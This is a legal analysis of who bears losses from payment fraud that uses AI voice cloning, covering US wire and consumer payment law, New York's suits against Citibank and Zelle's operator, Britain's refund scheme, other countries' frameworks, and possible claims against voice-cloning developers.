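Article 4A covers orders that a customer gives "orally", according to case materials from the University at Buffalo School of Law, so a phone call can start a wire. Suppose a fraudster clones the voice of the finance chief in the running case, phones the company's bank and orders a $900,000 wire. Nobody at the company authorized it, so the bank bears the loss unless its security procedure was good enough.

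| What the bank did | Who probably bears the $900,000 |
|---|---|
| Recognized the voice and sent the money, with no agreed procedure | Bank |
| Skipped a call-back that the agreed procedure required | Bank |
| Accepted a passcode the thief had stolen from the company's email, as agreed | Company, if the procedure was reasonable |
| Called the number on file, which the thief had diverted | Arguable |
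| Called the clerk, whom the cloned voice had already deceived, and the clerk approved | Company, if the clerk had authority to approve wires |

The fourth result depends partly on how the thief diverted the call. The customer could argue that its own people, systems and information played no part if the thief tricked the phone company, but it would probably lose that argument if the thief changed a setting in the customer's office phone system.

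A thief might clone the finance chief's voice from a speech on the company's website. The bank could then argue that the thief obtained information from "a source controlled by the customer", in which case the company's lack of fault would not matter. The company would reply that a public speech is not the kind of information the drafters meant, since the commentary is about safeguarding confidential security information.

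The company's reading is more sensible, but the statute's words are broad and none of these cases applied them to a voice. The company also has the burden of proof, and it may be unable to show whether the thief took the audio from its own website, a conference organizer's video or a phone call.

If the bank has to refund the wire, the company has less need for its funds transfer fraud cover. An insurer that has already paid the company could try to recover the money from the bank.

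### Can a voice still be a security procedure?

New York changed its definition of a security procedure on 3 June 2026. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2025), adds "sounds" and "biometrics" to the methods a procedure may use. It also provides that requiring an order to come from a known phone number "is not by itself a security procedure". The Illinois text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Security procedure* and the California text in Public.Law's *Commercial Code section 11201* contain the same additions.

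A bank can therefore agree with a customer to use voice recognition, but that satisfies only the first half of the second question. The bank must still persuade a judge that the method was commercially reasonable for that customer at the time of the thief's call. The bank is in a weaker position if it relied on a banker who happens to know the finance chief's voice, because nobody agreed to that as a check. Adding caller ID would not help much, because the voice check would still be informal and caller ID alone is insufficient under the definition.

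Choice Escrow suggests how a judge might treat a security method that criminals have learned to beat. Federal guidance from 2005 recommended combining at least two of three kinds of proof: something the user knows (such as a password), has (such as a card) or is (such as a fingerprint). BancorpSouth's password and device check met that standard. But by 2010 thieves could copy both, and the court accepted that two kinds of proof might no longer have been enough. The bank won because it had responded to the new threat by offering dual control.

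Voice recognition relies on something the user is, which voice cloning can imitate. If the voice is the only check, the bank is relying on a single factor, which was already inadequate under the 2005 guidance for moving money to other people. Under Patco, a bank's knowledge of recent frauds also counts against it if it leaves a weak check unchanged. A bank that accepted a $900,000 order to a new account based on a voice alone would have a poor case today.

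The bank's best defense would be evidence about its own software. A program that analyzes sound might detect clones much better than the human listeners Barrington and colleagues tested, but it might do worse against a clone made to fool it. The bank would need error rates measured against current cloning tools on ordinary phone lines, not just figures for how well the system tells one human from another.

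A bank can more easily defend voice recognition as one check among several. If it also requires a one-time code from the finance chief's phone and a second person's approval, the voice check need not stop every clone. A customer that turns down the extra checks because its executives prefer to give orders by phone may be bound by the weaker procedure it chose, as Choice was.

### When the clerk gives the order

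In the running case, the deepfake deceives the clerk instead of the bank, and the clerk orders the $900,000 wire through online banking. The analysis probably ends at the first question, whether the order was authorized. The company gave the clerk a login and the power to send wires, so the order is authorized even though the reason for it was false. The company therefore bears the loss, even if the bank's security was as poor as in Patco.

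The company could argue that the clerk had authority to make only payments the real finance chief had approved. The bank would answer that it did not know of that limit, and that under agency law a company is generally bound by an employee it has presented as able to act for it. The bank's argument is strong when the payment looks like others the clerk has sent, but weaker if the company had told the bank in writing that large wires need two approvers and the bank accepted a single approval.

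Such a written limit could help the company argue that one clerk could not bind it, and perhaps support a contract claim like the one the First Circuit left open in Patco. But the bank could refuse a limit that conflicts with its agreement with the company.

A claim of this kind reached a Texas court in 2025. According to *US Banks Sued After Artificial Intelligence Sparks $20,000 Fraudulent Transfer* (Emem, 2025), Gary Cunningham, 76, sued PlainsCapital Bank and Pathward without a lawyer, accusing them of gross negligence. He said criminals had hacked his email, cloned his voice and persuaded his accountant to send $20,000 to an account at Pathward instead of his usual Chase account. "There's no way that was me", he said, because he had been on a plane to Chicago. The outcome of the suit is unclear.

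If Article 4A applies to the transfer, both of Cunningham's claims would be hard to win. His accountant seems to have had authority to move his money, which would make the order authorized, and the First Circuit's reasoning would prevent him from suing for negligence instead. Against Pathward, if the name and account number did not match, he would need evidence that an employee knew of the mismatch, and most courts would still require him to seek a refund from his own bank. His alibi proves that the voice was not his, but the banks can accept this and still argue that the accountant ordered the payment.

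## Bank liability for consumer payments

In the United States, whether a bank must refund a consumer for a fraudulent payment depends largely on who ordered it. If a thief logs in with a stolen password and sends the money, federal law usually makes the bank refund nearly all of it, but a customer who is persuaded over the phone to send the money herself usually bears the loss. British law once made a similar distinction, but since October 2024 banks there have had to refund many customers who were tricked into sending the money themselves.

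### What counts as unauthorized

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 (EFTA) covers electronic payments to and from accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Regulation E contains the detailed rules, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the definition in the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorized if:

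- someone other than the consumer initiated it
- that person had no actual authority to initiate it
- the consumer received no benefit from it

Under Regulation E, a customer who gives a relative her password is generally responsible for the relative's transfers until she tells the bank to stop them. That rule does not apply if a thief got the password through fraud or robbery. The regulation therefore protects a customer who reads a texted security code to a caller posing as her bank, if the caller uses the code to take her money.

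Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025), in a case about Citibank, summarizes the limits on a customer's losses. A customer who reports a theft within two business days of discovering it loses at most $50. One who reports it later, but within sixty days, can lose up to $500. After that, there is no cap on losses that an earlier report would have prevented, though the bank has the burden of proof. If a thief takes $20,000 and the customer reports it the next day, the bank bears at least $19,950 of the loss.

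Carelessness does not raise these limits on a customer's liability, even if she wrote her PIN on her debit card. A federal commission had recommended counting certain kinds of negligence against customers, but Congress based the limits on how quickly they report the theft. Article 4A gives businesses much less protection, and they can lose the whole sum without being at fault.

Customers cannot sign away their rights under EFTA. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* makes customers responsible for transfer requests in their name "whether or not authorized", to the fullest extent the law permits. Where EFTA applies, the bank cannot shift losses to customers beyond the statutory limits, so the clause matters mainly for payments the statute does not cover.

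### One cloned voice, several outcomes

Suppose a fraudster clones the voice of a bank employee whom a customer knows, and phones her about a supposed threat to her savings. Small differences in what happens next decide who pays:

| What happens | Unauthorized under Regulation E? |
|---|---|
| She reads out a security code, and the fraudster uses it to send her money | Yes |
| She sends the money herself to a "safe account" | No, because she initiated the transfer |
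| The fraudster clones her voice instead and deceives an accountant who has her password, and the accountant sends the money | Probably not, because she gave the accountant the password |

The last row resembles the claim of Gary Cunningham, whose accountant sent $20,000 after receiving instructions in a cloned voice. Cunningham could argue that the accountant had actual authority to make only the payments that Cunningham himself had requested. But if the accountant used a login that Cunningham had supplied, the bank could rely on the exception for people to whom a customer gives access.

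A transfer can be unauthorized even if the customer made it. The CFPB treats a cash machine withdrawal as unauthorized if a robber forced the customer to make it, but Regulation E has no equivalent rule for customers whom a fraudster tricks into paying. Insurers draw a similar distinction when they argue that a payment is voluntary unless somebody forced it.

There is a sensible argument for treating payments made by a fraudster differently from payments a customer is tricked into making. The bank runs the login system, so it can act against stolen passwords, whereas a customer who sends her own money appears to the bank as the real account holder, which she is. But a customer who reads out a security code is no more careful than one who moves her money to a supposed "safe account". The bank may also see the same warning signs in both cases, such as an unusually large payment to a new recipient.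 The rule depends on who made the payment, which is easy to prove but is weak evidence of who could have stopped the fraud.

Customers who authorized the payment themselves have to find a claim outside Regulation E, with mixed results. Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old PNC Bank customer, lost $390,000 to a scam that began with a fake antivirus bill and involved gold coins. PNC said it had no obligation to intervene, but a state judge allowed his lawsuit to proceed (Place, 2026, *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?*). A Texas man lost nearly $4 million from family trusts to a romance scam, and a federal judge in New York dismissed his claim that Citibank had ignored red flags (Law360, *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*).

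### New York v. Citibank

Even customers whose passwords were stolen may lose their protection if the thief sent the money by wire. EFTA excludes certain transfers over networks that banks use mainly among themselves, and banks have long understood this exclusion to cover all consumer wires. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, challenged that view in January 2024 by suing Citibank over thefts from its customers' online accounts.

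She alleges in her complaint that Citibank told victims to visit a branch and sign a notarized affidavit before it would investigate, and then used details from some affidavits to deny the claims. It matters which statute applies because, under Regulation E, a bank must begin investigating promptly after an oral or written report and cannot wait for the customer to supply more information.

James argues that a wire has separate parts. When a thief orders a wire through a customer's online account, the order also authorizes Citibank to withdraw the money from that account. Citibank then sends its own funds to another bank over a network such as Fedwire, which consumers cannot use directly. James argues that the exclusion covers only the bank-to-bank part, so EFTA still protects the customer against the withdrawal. Citibank argues that a wire is a single transfer.

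On 21 January 2025, Oetken allowed this part of the case to proceed. The exclusion covers a transfer "made by a financial institution on behalf of a consumer" through a wire service. He reasoned that a bank makes the interbank transfer on the customer's behalf, but the customer, or a thief posing as her, makes the initial request. He also thought Citibank could not say where a wire begins. For example, if someone gives a roommate cash to wire to their landlord, few people would consider handing over the cash to be part of the wire.

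Citibank's best objection was that this reading makes the exclusion unnecessary. Only banks have accounts on the wire networks, so the interbank part would not have counted as a consumer transfer even without the exclusion. Oetken replied that Congress could have been thinking of a customer in 1978 who asked for a wire in person at a branch, and worried that the electronic message the bank then sent would fall under the new statute. He added that legislators sometimes include unnecessary exclusions to be safe.

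Citibank's position has more support in the exclusion's history than in its wording. When the Federal Reserve issued Regulation E in 1979, it put the exclusion under the heading "Wire transfers", and its 1990 commentary described Fedwire transfers from consumer accounts as exempt. Several courts had also treated wires as outside EFTA. Oetken answered that none of those courts had considered splitting a wire into parts, and that the Federal Reserve had accepted in the same commentary that different rules could govern different parts of one payment.

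The CFPB had supported New York's reading in a 2024 brief (CFPB, *New York v. Citibank, N.A.*). Banks' trade groups sided with Citibank, warning that liability for wires could lead banks to limit online wires, charge more for them or stop offering them to consumers (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

The Second Circuit agreed on 17 September 2025 to hear an early appeal on whether the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) covers online wire transfers, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025). The appeal also concerns transfers between a customer's own accounts, according to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire Fraud* (2025). Thieves often use such transfers to gather a customer's savings into one account before wiring the money out.

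The judges "seemed responsive" to Citibank at the argument on 6 April 2026, according to Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). The appeal was still pending on 4 May, when Cozen O'Connor expected a ruling later in the year (*Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire Transfers*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Some other courts have accepted Oetken's approach, while others, including courts in California, have rejected it.

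If a thief wires $40,000 from a consumer's account and she reports it the next day, New York's reading of the law limits her loss to $50. Under Citibank's reading, Article 4A applies, and she could lose the whole $40,000 if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Even if New York won completely, banks would not have to refund a customer who ordered the wire herself because a cloned voice deceived her.

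### The suit against Zelle's operator

James's other major case, against Early Warning Services, could help people who sent the money themselves, because she based it on state law instead of EFTA. Seven large American banks own the company, which operates Zelle, a payment network for sending money directly between bank accounts. James alleges that the company rushed Zelle to market without basic safeguards, adopted some of them only in 2023, four years after proposing them, and advertised the service as secure. She says fraud on Zelle cost consumers more than $1 billion between 2019 and 2022. Some losses came from hacked accounts, and others from fraudsters who impersonated banks, government offices or utilities.

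On 20 July 2026, Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond of a New York trial court let most of the state attorney general's suit against Zelle's operator go forward. The operator had argued that it was not liable for "passive nonfeasance", or failing to act, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026). According to the Consumer Finance Monitor, the judge held that the complaint described misconduct by the company itself in how it designed, ran, monitored and marketed Zelle. She had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true.

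The judge also noted that the operator keeps its fees from fraudulent payments, and she thought this raised the question of whether it had approved of them. That inference seems weak, because a company can collect a standard fee without approving of what a customer does. The claim about advertising looks stronger. If the company knew that fraud was common and told customers the service was safe, the fact that a customer authorized her own payment is no defense. The company says reports of fraud have always been exceptionally low, and it plans to appeal.

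The CFPB dropped a similar federal case in March 2025. James's suit may partly replace it in New York, but a lawsuit by an attorney general does not give each deceived customer a right to a refund, whereas Britain has created that right.

### How Britain came to refund deceived customers

In Philipp v Barclays Bank (2023), the UK Supreme Court refused to make a bank liable for carrying out a payment that its customer had been tricked into authorising. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out a customer's clear instruction promptly, not to question whether the payment is wise. Because Philipp had given the instruction herself, Barclays had no duty to refuse it. The court left open only a narrower claim that the bank had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

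Many British banks were already refunding some victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud under a voluntary code. APP fraud is the British term for fraud in which a criminal deceives a customer into making a payment. In 2023, banks that had signed the code repaid 68% of the money their customers lost to these frauds, while firms outside it repaid 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The 17% figure excludes TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

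The mandatory scheme began on 7 October 2024. Its main rules are:

- It covers payments between UK accounts over two systems, Faster Payments and the high-value system CHAPS.
- The customer's bank must normally refund her within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim.
- The bank that received the money must bear half of the refund.
- The customer's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- The bank may refuse if the customer failed to meet a standard of caution through gross negligence, which is a much higher bar than ordinary carelessness.

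The standard of caution requires customers to take notice of warnings, report a suspected fraud promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to police involvement. Banks cannot apply this exception or the excess to customers whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

If a caller using a cloned voice persuades a customer to send £20,000 to another British bank, and her bank applies the full £100 excess, she gets back £19,900. Each bank pays £9,950 of that, or less if they recover some of the money. She does not have to prove that the voice was synthetic, because the rule does not depend on how the fraudster deceived her.

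The scheme has large gaps, though. It excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. Philipp would have received nothing, because her money went abroad. Even if she had sent it to a British account, the cap would have limited her reimbursement to 12% of her loss. The scheme also protects very small businesses and charities, but the company in the running case is almost certainly too large to qualify.

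### How much do British customers get back?

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, the PSR, reports that firms repaid £316 million in the scheme's first eighteen months, or 88% of the money in eligible claims. It sets this beside a 61% rate for 2024 from the trade body UK Finance, while acknowledging that the two figures are not directly comparable. Several percentages are in circulation, and they measure different things:

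| Share repaid | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 54% before the scheme, 65% after | All the APP fraud losses in Frontier Economics' comparison, including some outside the scheme |
| 88% | Losses in claims that banks accepted as eligible, from October 2024 to March 2026 |
| 97% | Claims within the scheme's scope, in the PSR's summary of the evaluation |
| 61% | UK Finance's figure for personal accounts in 2024, on a different definition |

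The rise from 54% to 65% is the best measure of what changed for victims, because it includes people the scheme doesn't cover. Customers made about 438,300 claims in those eighteen months, and firms treated roughly 31% of them as ineligible. According to the consumer group Which?, the share of claims rejected rose from 27% to 33% over the first three quarters. A rejection may be fair, since the claim may really be a dispute about faulty goods, but a victim who sent money abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange could also receive nothing.

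Repayment still depends partly on the victim's bank. Frontier Economics found that repayment rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, although some of that spread comes from differences in how firms recorded their data.

Most of these frauds are small. The £316 million refunded across 301,500 eligible claims averages about £1,050 per claim, far less than the corporate wires in the American cases. The £85,000 cap therefore affects few customers, since it covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full and more than 95% of their total value.

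### Did the refund rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics compared the scheme's first year with April to December 2023, before banks knew the final rules. The monthly value of APP fraud over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the scheme's first year, equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of fraudulent payments fell from around 40,000 a month to 35,000. But UK Finance reported more APP claims in 2025 than in 2024. Frontier Economics counts frauds when they happen, while UK Finance counts claims when banks close them, so its 2025 figure may include much older frauds.

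It is harder to say how much of the fall the scheme caused, because it applied to every firm at once and left no similar group of British banks for comparison. Frontier Economics says it could not measure the policy's effect while controlling for everything else. The PSR is less careful when it says that the number of frauds fell by nearly 35,000 "due to the policy".

The evaluation contains some good evidence that the rule changed what banks did. Receiving banks now had to bear half of eligible losses, and firms reported new efforts to find accounts that criminals used to collect stolen money. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said its chief executive had ordered a review of its fraud controls because of the potential cost of refunds. It called the scheme "the main driver behind the investment", which included new software and a way to hold risky payments.

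Fraud also fell most at the firms with the highest rates beforehand. Frontier Economics treats this as a sign that the scheme worked, since those firms had the most to gain from improving. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next without any new policy, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the interviews.

The timing also makes the scheme's effect unclear. In the first half of 2024, before the scheme began, APP fraud losses were already 18% lower than a year earlier, according to the PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026). Banks may have been preparing for rules the regulator had finalized in December 2023, or fraud may have been falling for other reasons.

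To make its comparison consistent, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which excludes most losses from frauds that victims are slow to report. Victims of investment fraud may take eighteen months on average to report it, so the first year's data cannot show whether the scheme reduced those losses.

Some fraud may have moved to international payments, which the scheme does not cover. Losses from international APP fraud rose by £39 million a year. Frontier Economics subtracted banks' extra costs from the £73 million fall and put the scheme's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. It then added £18 million for a possible fall in frauds that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted the whole £39 million as if the scheme had caused it. The result was between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the true figure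 is probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown, partly through AI. That growth is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

### Have customers become careless?

The PSR found no sign that customers take less care when somebody else pays, a common objection to refunds. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not been careful enough. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment fraud* (2026) likewise reports no evidence of significant moral hazard.

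The 3% figure is a poor measure of how careful customers are. A bank can reject a claim on this ground only if it can show gross negligence, so the figure leaves out customers who were slightly careless. It would also leave out a customer who ignored her suspicions because she expected a refund, unless the bank could prove it.

A better reason to doubt the objection is that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and people cannot become less careful because of a refund they have never heard of. But this also makes the first year a weak test of the objection, because customers could behave differently once the scheme is well known.

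### What a name check can catch

Britain also uses confirmation of payee, which shows customers before they pay whether the name they entered matches the name on the recipient's account. In the Studco case, this check would probably have revealed before the first payment that the account did not belong to Olympic Steel.

The name check tests whether the money is going to the named person, but not whether that person should receive it, so it is less useful when the customer believes the fraudster's story. A fake bank employee can claim that the account holder is the bank's security officer and tell her to enter that person's real name, which will then match. In the running case, the fake finance chief could likewise give the clerk the account holder's real name.

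British data do not show how much fraud the check prevents. The largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, covering about 90% of payments on the two systems. More firms had to adopt it in October 2023, and others in October 2024, when mandatory refunds also began. Frontier Economics believes most of the effect came earlier, but it could not separate the effect of the later expansions from that of the refund scheme.

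The PSR is reviewing the scheme, and its roadmap schedules a formal consultation for December 2026. One criticism in the evaluation is that the scheme puts nearly all the financial pressure on banks, although many frauds begin on social media or with a phone call. Other jurisdictions have tried to involve the companies that carry the fraudster's messages.

### Phone companies and online platforms

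Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, can require phone companies as well as banks to cover a customer's losses. It applies when a fraudster impersonates a legitimate organization, lures a customer to a fake website and uses the details she enters there to take her money. The bank pays if it failed in a listed duty, such as sending real-time alerts. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed in one of its own, such as filtering text messages for known malicious links, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss, though she can still pursue a complaint.

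The framework does not cover payments that customers make themselves, or cases in which a customer gives a fraudster her password over the phone. It will therefore usually not cover fraud that uses a cloned voice.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, lets the government designate industries that must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The government chose banks, phone companies and some digital platforms first. Companies that break the rules can be fined tens of millions of Australian dollars. A victim can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, but refunds are not automatic, and she may have to show what the company did wrong. If several companies failed, they can share the loss.

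European Union negotiators reached a provisional deal on a new payment services regulation in November 2025. It would require a bank to refund a customer who was manipulated into paying by a fraudster posing as the bank, provided that she reports the fraud to the police and tells the bank. An online platform that had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to reimburse the bank. Separate rules have required euro-area banks to offer payee name checks since October 2025.

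Because the European refund depends on whom the fraudster impersonates, the same software could produce different results in different places:

| What the fraudster does | United States | Britain | Singapore | EU, under the 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals a password through a fake bank website and sends the money | Bank, apart from the first $50, if EFTA applies and the customer reports promptly | Usually the bank | Bank or phone company if it failed in a duty; otherwise the customer | Usually the bank |
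| Uses the cloned voice of a bank employee to persuade the customer to pay | Usually the customer | Both banks, up to £85,000 | Outside the framework | Bank |
| Uses the cloned voice of the customer's daughter to persuade her to pay | Usually the customer | Both banks, up to £85,000 | Outside the framework | Usually the customer |

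## Whether the loss can be passed to the AI developer

A company that recovers nothing from its insurer, its supplier or the banks has one possible defendant left, the AI developer whose software produced the fake. No American court appears to have made a developer repay a victim of payment fraud. Victims often cannot tell which tool the fraudster used, and even when they can, tort law seldom compensates someone who had no dealings with the developer for a purely financial loss. The claim is still easy to sympathize with, because some developers will clone a voice for a few dollars without checking that its owner agreed.

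### Who would bring the claim?

If the insurer in the running case pays $100,000 under the social engineering sublimit, it can sue the developer for that amount by subrogation, but its claim is no stronger than the company's would have been. The company keeps its own claim for the other $800,000.

Many states also have a made-whole rule, which lets the insured recover its uninsured loss first unless the policy says otherwise. The insurer might therefore receive nothing from a $300,000 settlement with the developer. If the insurer had paid $850,000 under the computer fraud limit, the company would receive the first $50,000 and the insurer the remaining $250,000. Insurers are better equipped than most victims to bring a difficult test case, but low sublimits give them little reason to try.

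### Which tool made the voice?

Investigators can sometimes trace a cloned voice to the software that produced it. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice, and the security firm Pindrop linked the audio to ElevenLabs' software within days. ElevenLabs suspended the user responsible, according to news reports. Recordings of that call circulated widely, but a live call to an accounts clerk usually leaves no audio to analyze.

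The loss from a faked video call is even harder to pass to a developer, because the fraudster may have used one company's tool for the voice, another's for the face and a third's to draft the script. Each developer can then argue that its own part was harmless.

Courts have occasionally let victims sue without identifying which manufacturer's product hurt them. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), California's highest court allowed a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken to sue several manufacturers that had used the same formula, with each liable according to its share of the market. New York's highest court refused to extend market-share liability to handguns in Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), partly because the manufacturers' marketing had differed. Voice-cloning tools look more like handguns, since a developer with strict consent checks should not have to pay for losses caused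 by another developer's tool that had none.

### What developers check

In early 2025, Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products by trying to clone existing audio of one of its employees. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. News reports give the details:

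| Product | What it required before cloning a voice | How a fraudster could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | Confirmation, usually by checking a box, of the right to clone the voice | Check the box |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded in real time | Play a recording from a computer, as the testers did |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Generate the statement with a clone made elsewhere |

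ElevenLabs charged $5 and Resemble AI $1, while the others charged nothing, according to NBC Miami. Four of the six companies required only a name and email address to open an account, Claburn reported in The Register, so even a complete log of who cloned which voice might lead only to a false name. That would hinder the police more than a victim suing the developer, because the victim needs to prove only which product the fraudster used.

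NBC Miami called Descript's safeguard somewhat effective, while IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that it could be bypassed easily. Both descriptions are fair. The statement Descript requires is hard to fake without a clone of the voice, but four competitors would supply a clone if the user checked a box, so their weaker safeguards undermined Descript's.

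Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the study used a small sample, relied partly on companies' self-reports, and did not get answers from every company. The study also tested how easily someone could clone a voice without consent, rather than how often fraudsters use these products.

A newer test suggests that at least one company has added a check that does not work. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) asked state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against Speechify. UCLA law students who tested the product for the complaint found that it now asked users to read a script aloud before cloning a voice, but it accepted any words, and users could skip the step by uploading a file. The students then had cloned voices read known scam scripts, including one in which a boss, stuck in a confidential meeting,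 asks an employee to buy gift cards. According to the complaint, Speechify blocked none of them.

This is an advocacy group's argument against a single company. The failure it reports is still useful evidence for a victim, because comparing a recording with a script is a routine task for speech recognition software.

Consumer Reports recommended audio consent statements and watermarks, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). A watermark here is a signal hidden in generated audio that software can detect. Developers can also block particular voices, as ElevenLabs said in 2024 that it was doing for some political candidates. In the running case, these measures would have done different jobs:

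| Safeguard | Could it have stopped the fake finance chief? | Could it help a later lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent statement with changing words, which software compares with the voice | Often, if other tools had one too | Yes, as proof that a safer design was practical |
| List of blocked voices | No, because few finance chiefs are famous enough to be on one | Hardly |
| Screening of scripts | Perhaps, though an urgent payment request resembles ordinary office talk | Yes, if the developer ignored an alert |
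| Watermark | Only if the phone or meeting software looked for it | Yes, if someone recorded the call and the signal survived |
| Log of accounts and generated audio | No | Yes, it could identify the tool |

Watermarks and logs make a developer easier to sue, so a developer worried only about lawsuits would have reason to avoid both unless the law requires them.

### A duty to strangers

Negligence requires a duty of care, and people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The closest precedents concern banks that dealt with impostors. In Huggins v. Citibank (2003), a thief obtained credit cards in another man's name, and the man sued the banks for "negligent enablement of imposter fraud". South Carolina's Supreme Court accepted that such harm was foreseeable but held that the banks owed no duty to someone who was not their customer.

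Alabama's highest court had decided otherwise in Patrick v. Union State Bank (1996), after an impostor opened an account with a woman's stolen license and she went to jail over bad checks. But the plaintiffs in both cases were the people whose identities the thieves had used. In the running case that person is the finance chief, while the company is more like a shopkeeper who accepted one of the bad checks. Tennessee's ELVIS Act fits the company badly for the same reason. It protects people against unauthorized use of their voices, and the finance chief, whose voice was used, did not lose the $900,000.

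Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank (2002) is closer to the company's position, and the victim lost. A fraudster persuaded Eisenberg to wire money to a Wachovia account whose name suggested the investment bank Bear Stearns. The Fourth Circuit held that Wachovia owed no duty of care to a noncustomer whom its customer had defrauded.

Product liability could avoid part of this problem, because manufacturers can be liable to bystanders. The company would first have to show that an online service is a product. A federal judge in Florida accepted this in 2025 for some claims about the design of the chatbot app Character.AI, but only at an early stage of the case. The company would then argue that a voice-cloning tool without a working consent check is defectively designed, and that Descript's statement showed a better design was available. The developer would answer that its tool did what its customer wanted.

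### The website that printed checks for thieves

The best precedent for holding a toolmaker responsible for fraud is *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (McKeown, 2010), a Ninth Circuit decision about a website called Qchex. A user typed in bank account details, a payee and an amount. Qchex turned these into a valid check and sent it to the payee by email or post. For most of its six years in operation, Qchex did not verify that the user controlled the account.

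Qchex froze over 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks for more than $402 million, over half the value of all the checks drawn through the site. In 2005 Qchex began sending a few cents to new users' bank accounts and asking them to report the amount. The test did not cover emailed checks, and a user who passed it for one bank account could draw checks on others.

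Qchex argued that users created the checks, because no check would exist without their input. Judge Margaret McKeown replied that by this logic a publishing house does not create books, because an author supplies the words. She held that Qchex had caused harm "through its own deeds", and that the FTC had to prove the injury was a predictable consequence of those deeds, not that the company knew about each fraud.

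A voice-cloning company resembles Qchex in some ways. The user supplies a voice sample and a script, and the company's software turns them into speech that sounds genuine to the person it deceives. Verifying the speaker's consent would serve roughly the purpose that Qchex's small deposits were meant to serve.

Cloning products differ greatly from Qchex, however. Over half of the money drawn through Qchex came from accounts it later froze, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a cloning product. Cloning products also have legitimate uses, such as translation and speech for people with disabilities, which a court would weigh against the harm. The FTC must also show that victims could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Someone whose account Qchex debited had no chance to object, whereas the clerk could have called the finance chief's usual number. But McKeown's opinion mentions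 a woman who wired $3,000 to Nigeria after receiving a bad Qchex check, so the rule may also cover victims who send the money themselves.

The biggest difference is that only the government can enforce the FTC Act, so neither the company nor its insurer could bring a case like Neovi. The FTC won $535,358 from Qchex's operators, about 13 cents for every $100 drawn from the frozen accounts. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of obtaining such money.

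Many states let private victims sue under similar statutes, but the remedies vary. California's Unfair Competition Law generally lets a private plaintiff recover only money that the defendant obtained from the plaintiff. A developer receives at most a subscription fee, which the fraudster pays.

### Helping someone else's fraud

The company could instead claim that the developer aided and abetted the fraud. The Supreme Court has made such claims harder in two unanimous decisions about federal law. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies whose services the Islamic State had used. The Court held that offering a general service to everyone and failing to remove the terrorists did not amount to aiding and abetting without conscious participation in the attack.

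In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun makers, whose weapons had reached drug cartels, knew some dealers were selling illegally and kept supplying them. The Court found this too general to amount to aiding and abetting because Mexico had not shown that the companies wanted the illegal sales to succeed.

Under these standards, a developer that sells the same cloning tool to podcasters and fraudsters is fairly safe from an aiding claim unless it knew about the particular scheme or designed its product for crime. A company that markets software to fraudsters would be easier to hold liable, but it would probably be about as hard to find as the thief.

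Neither decision overrules Neovi, because McKeown expressly avoided relying on the theory that Qchex had aided somebody else. Taamneh also suggested that the plaintiffs might have had a better claim if the companies had breached an independent duty. A victim would therefore do better to argue that the developer was itself careless, but that argument again depends on whether the developer owed a stranger any duty.

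### The criminal in the middle

A crime usually does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. An insurer suing the developer by subrogation would have to argue that the developer remains responsible despite foreseeable acts by a thief and a deceived clerk, although insurers argue the opposite when they deny that a loss was "direct".

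The developer's better argument is that the fraud would have happened anyway. If its product had demanded proof of consent, the fraudster could have cloned the voice on another service. McKeown rejected a similar defense under the FTC Act, writing that it did not matter if victims "would have been harmed by someone else". But a negligence claim normally requires proof that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness.

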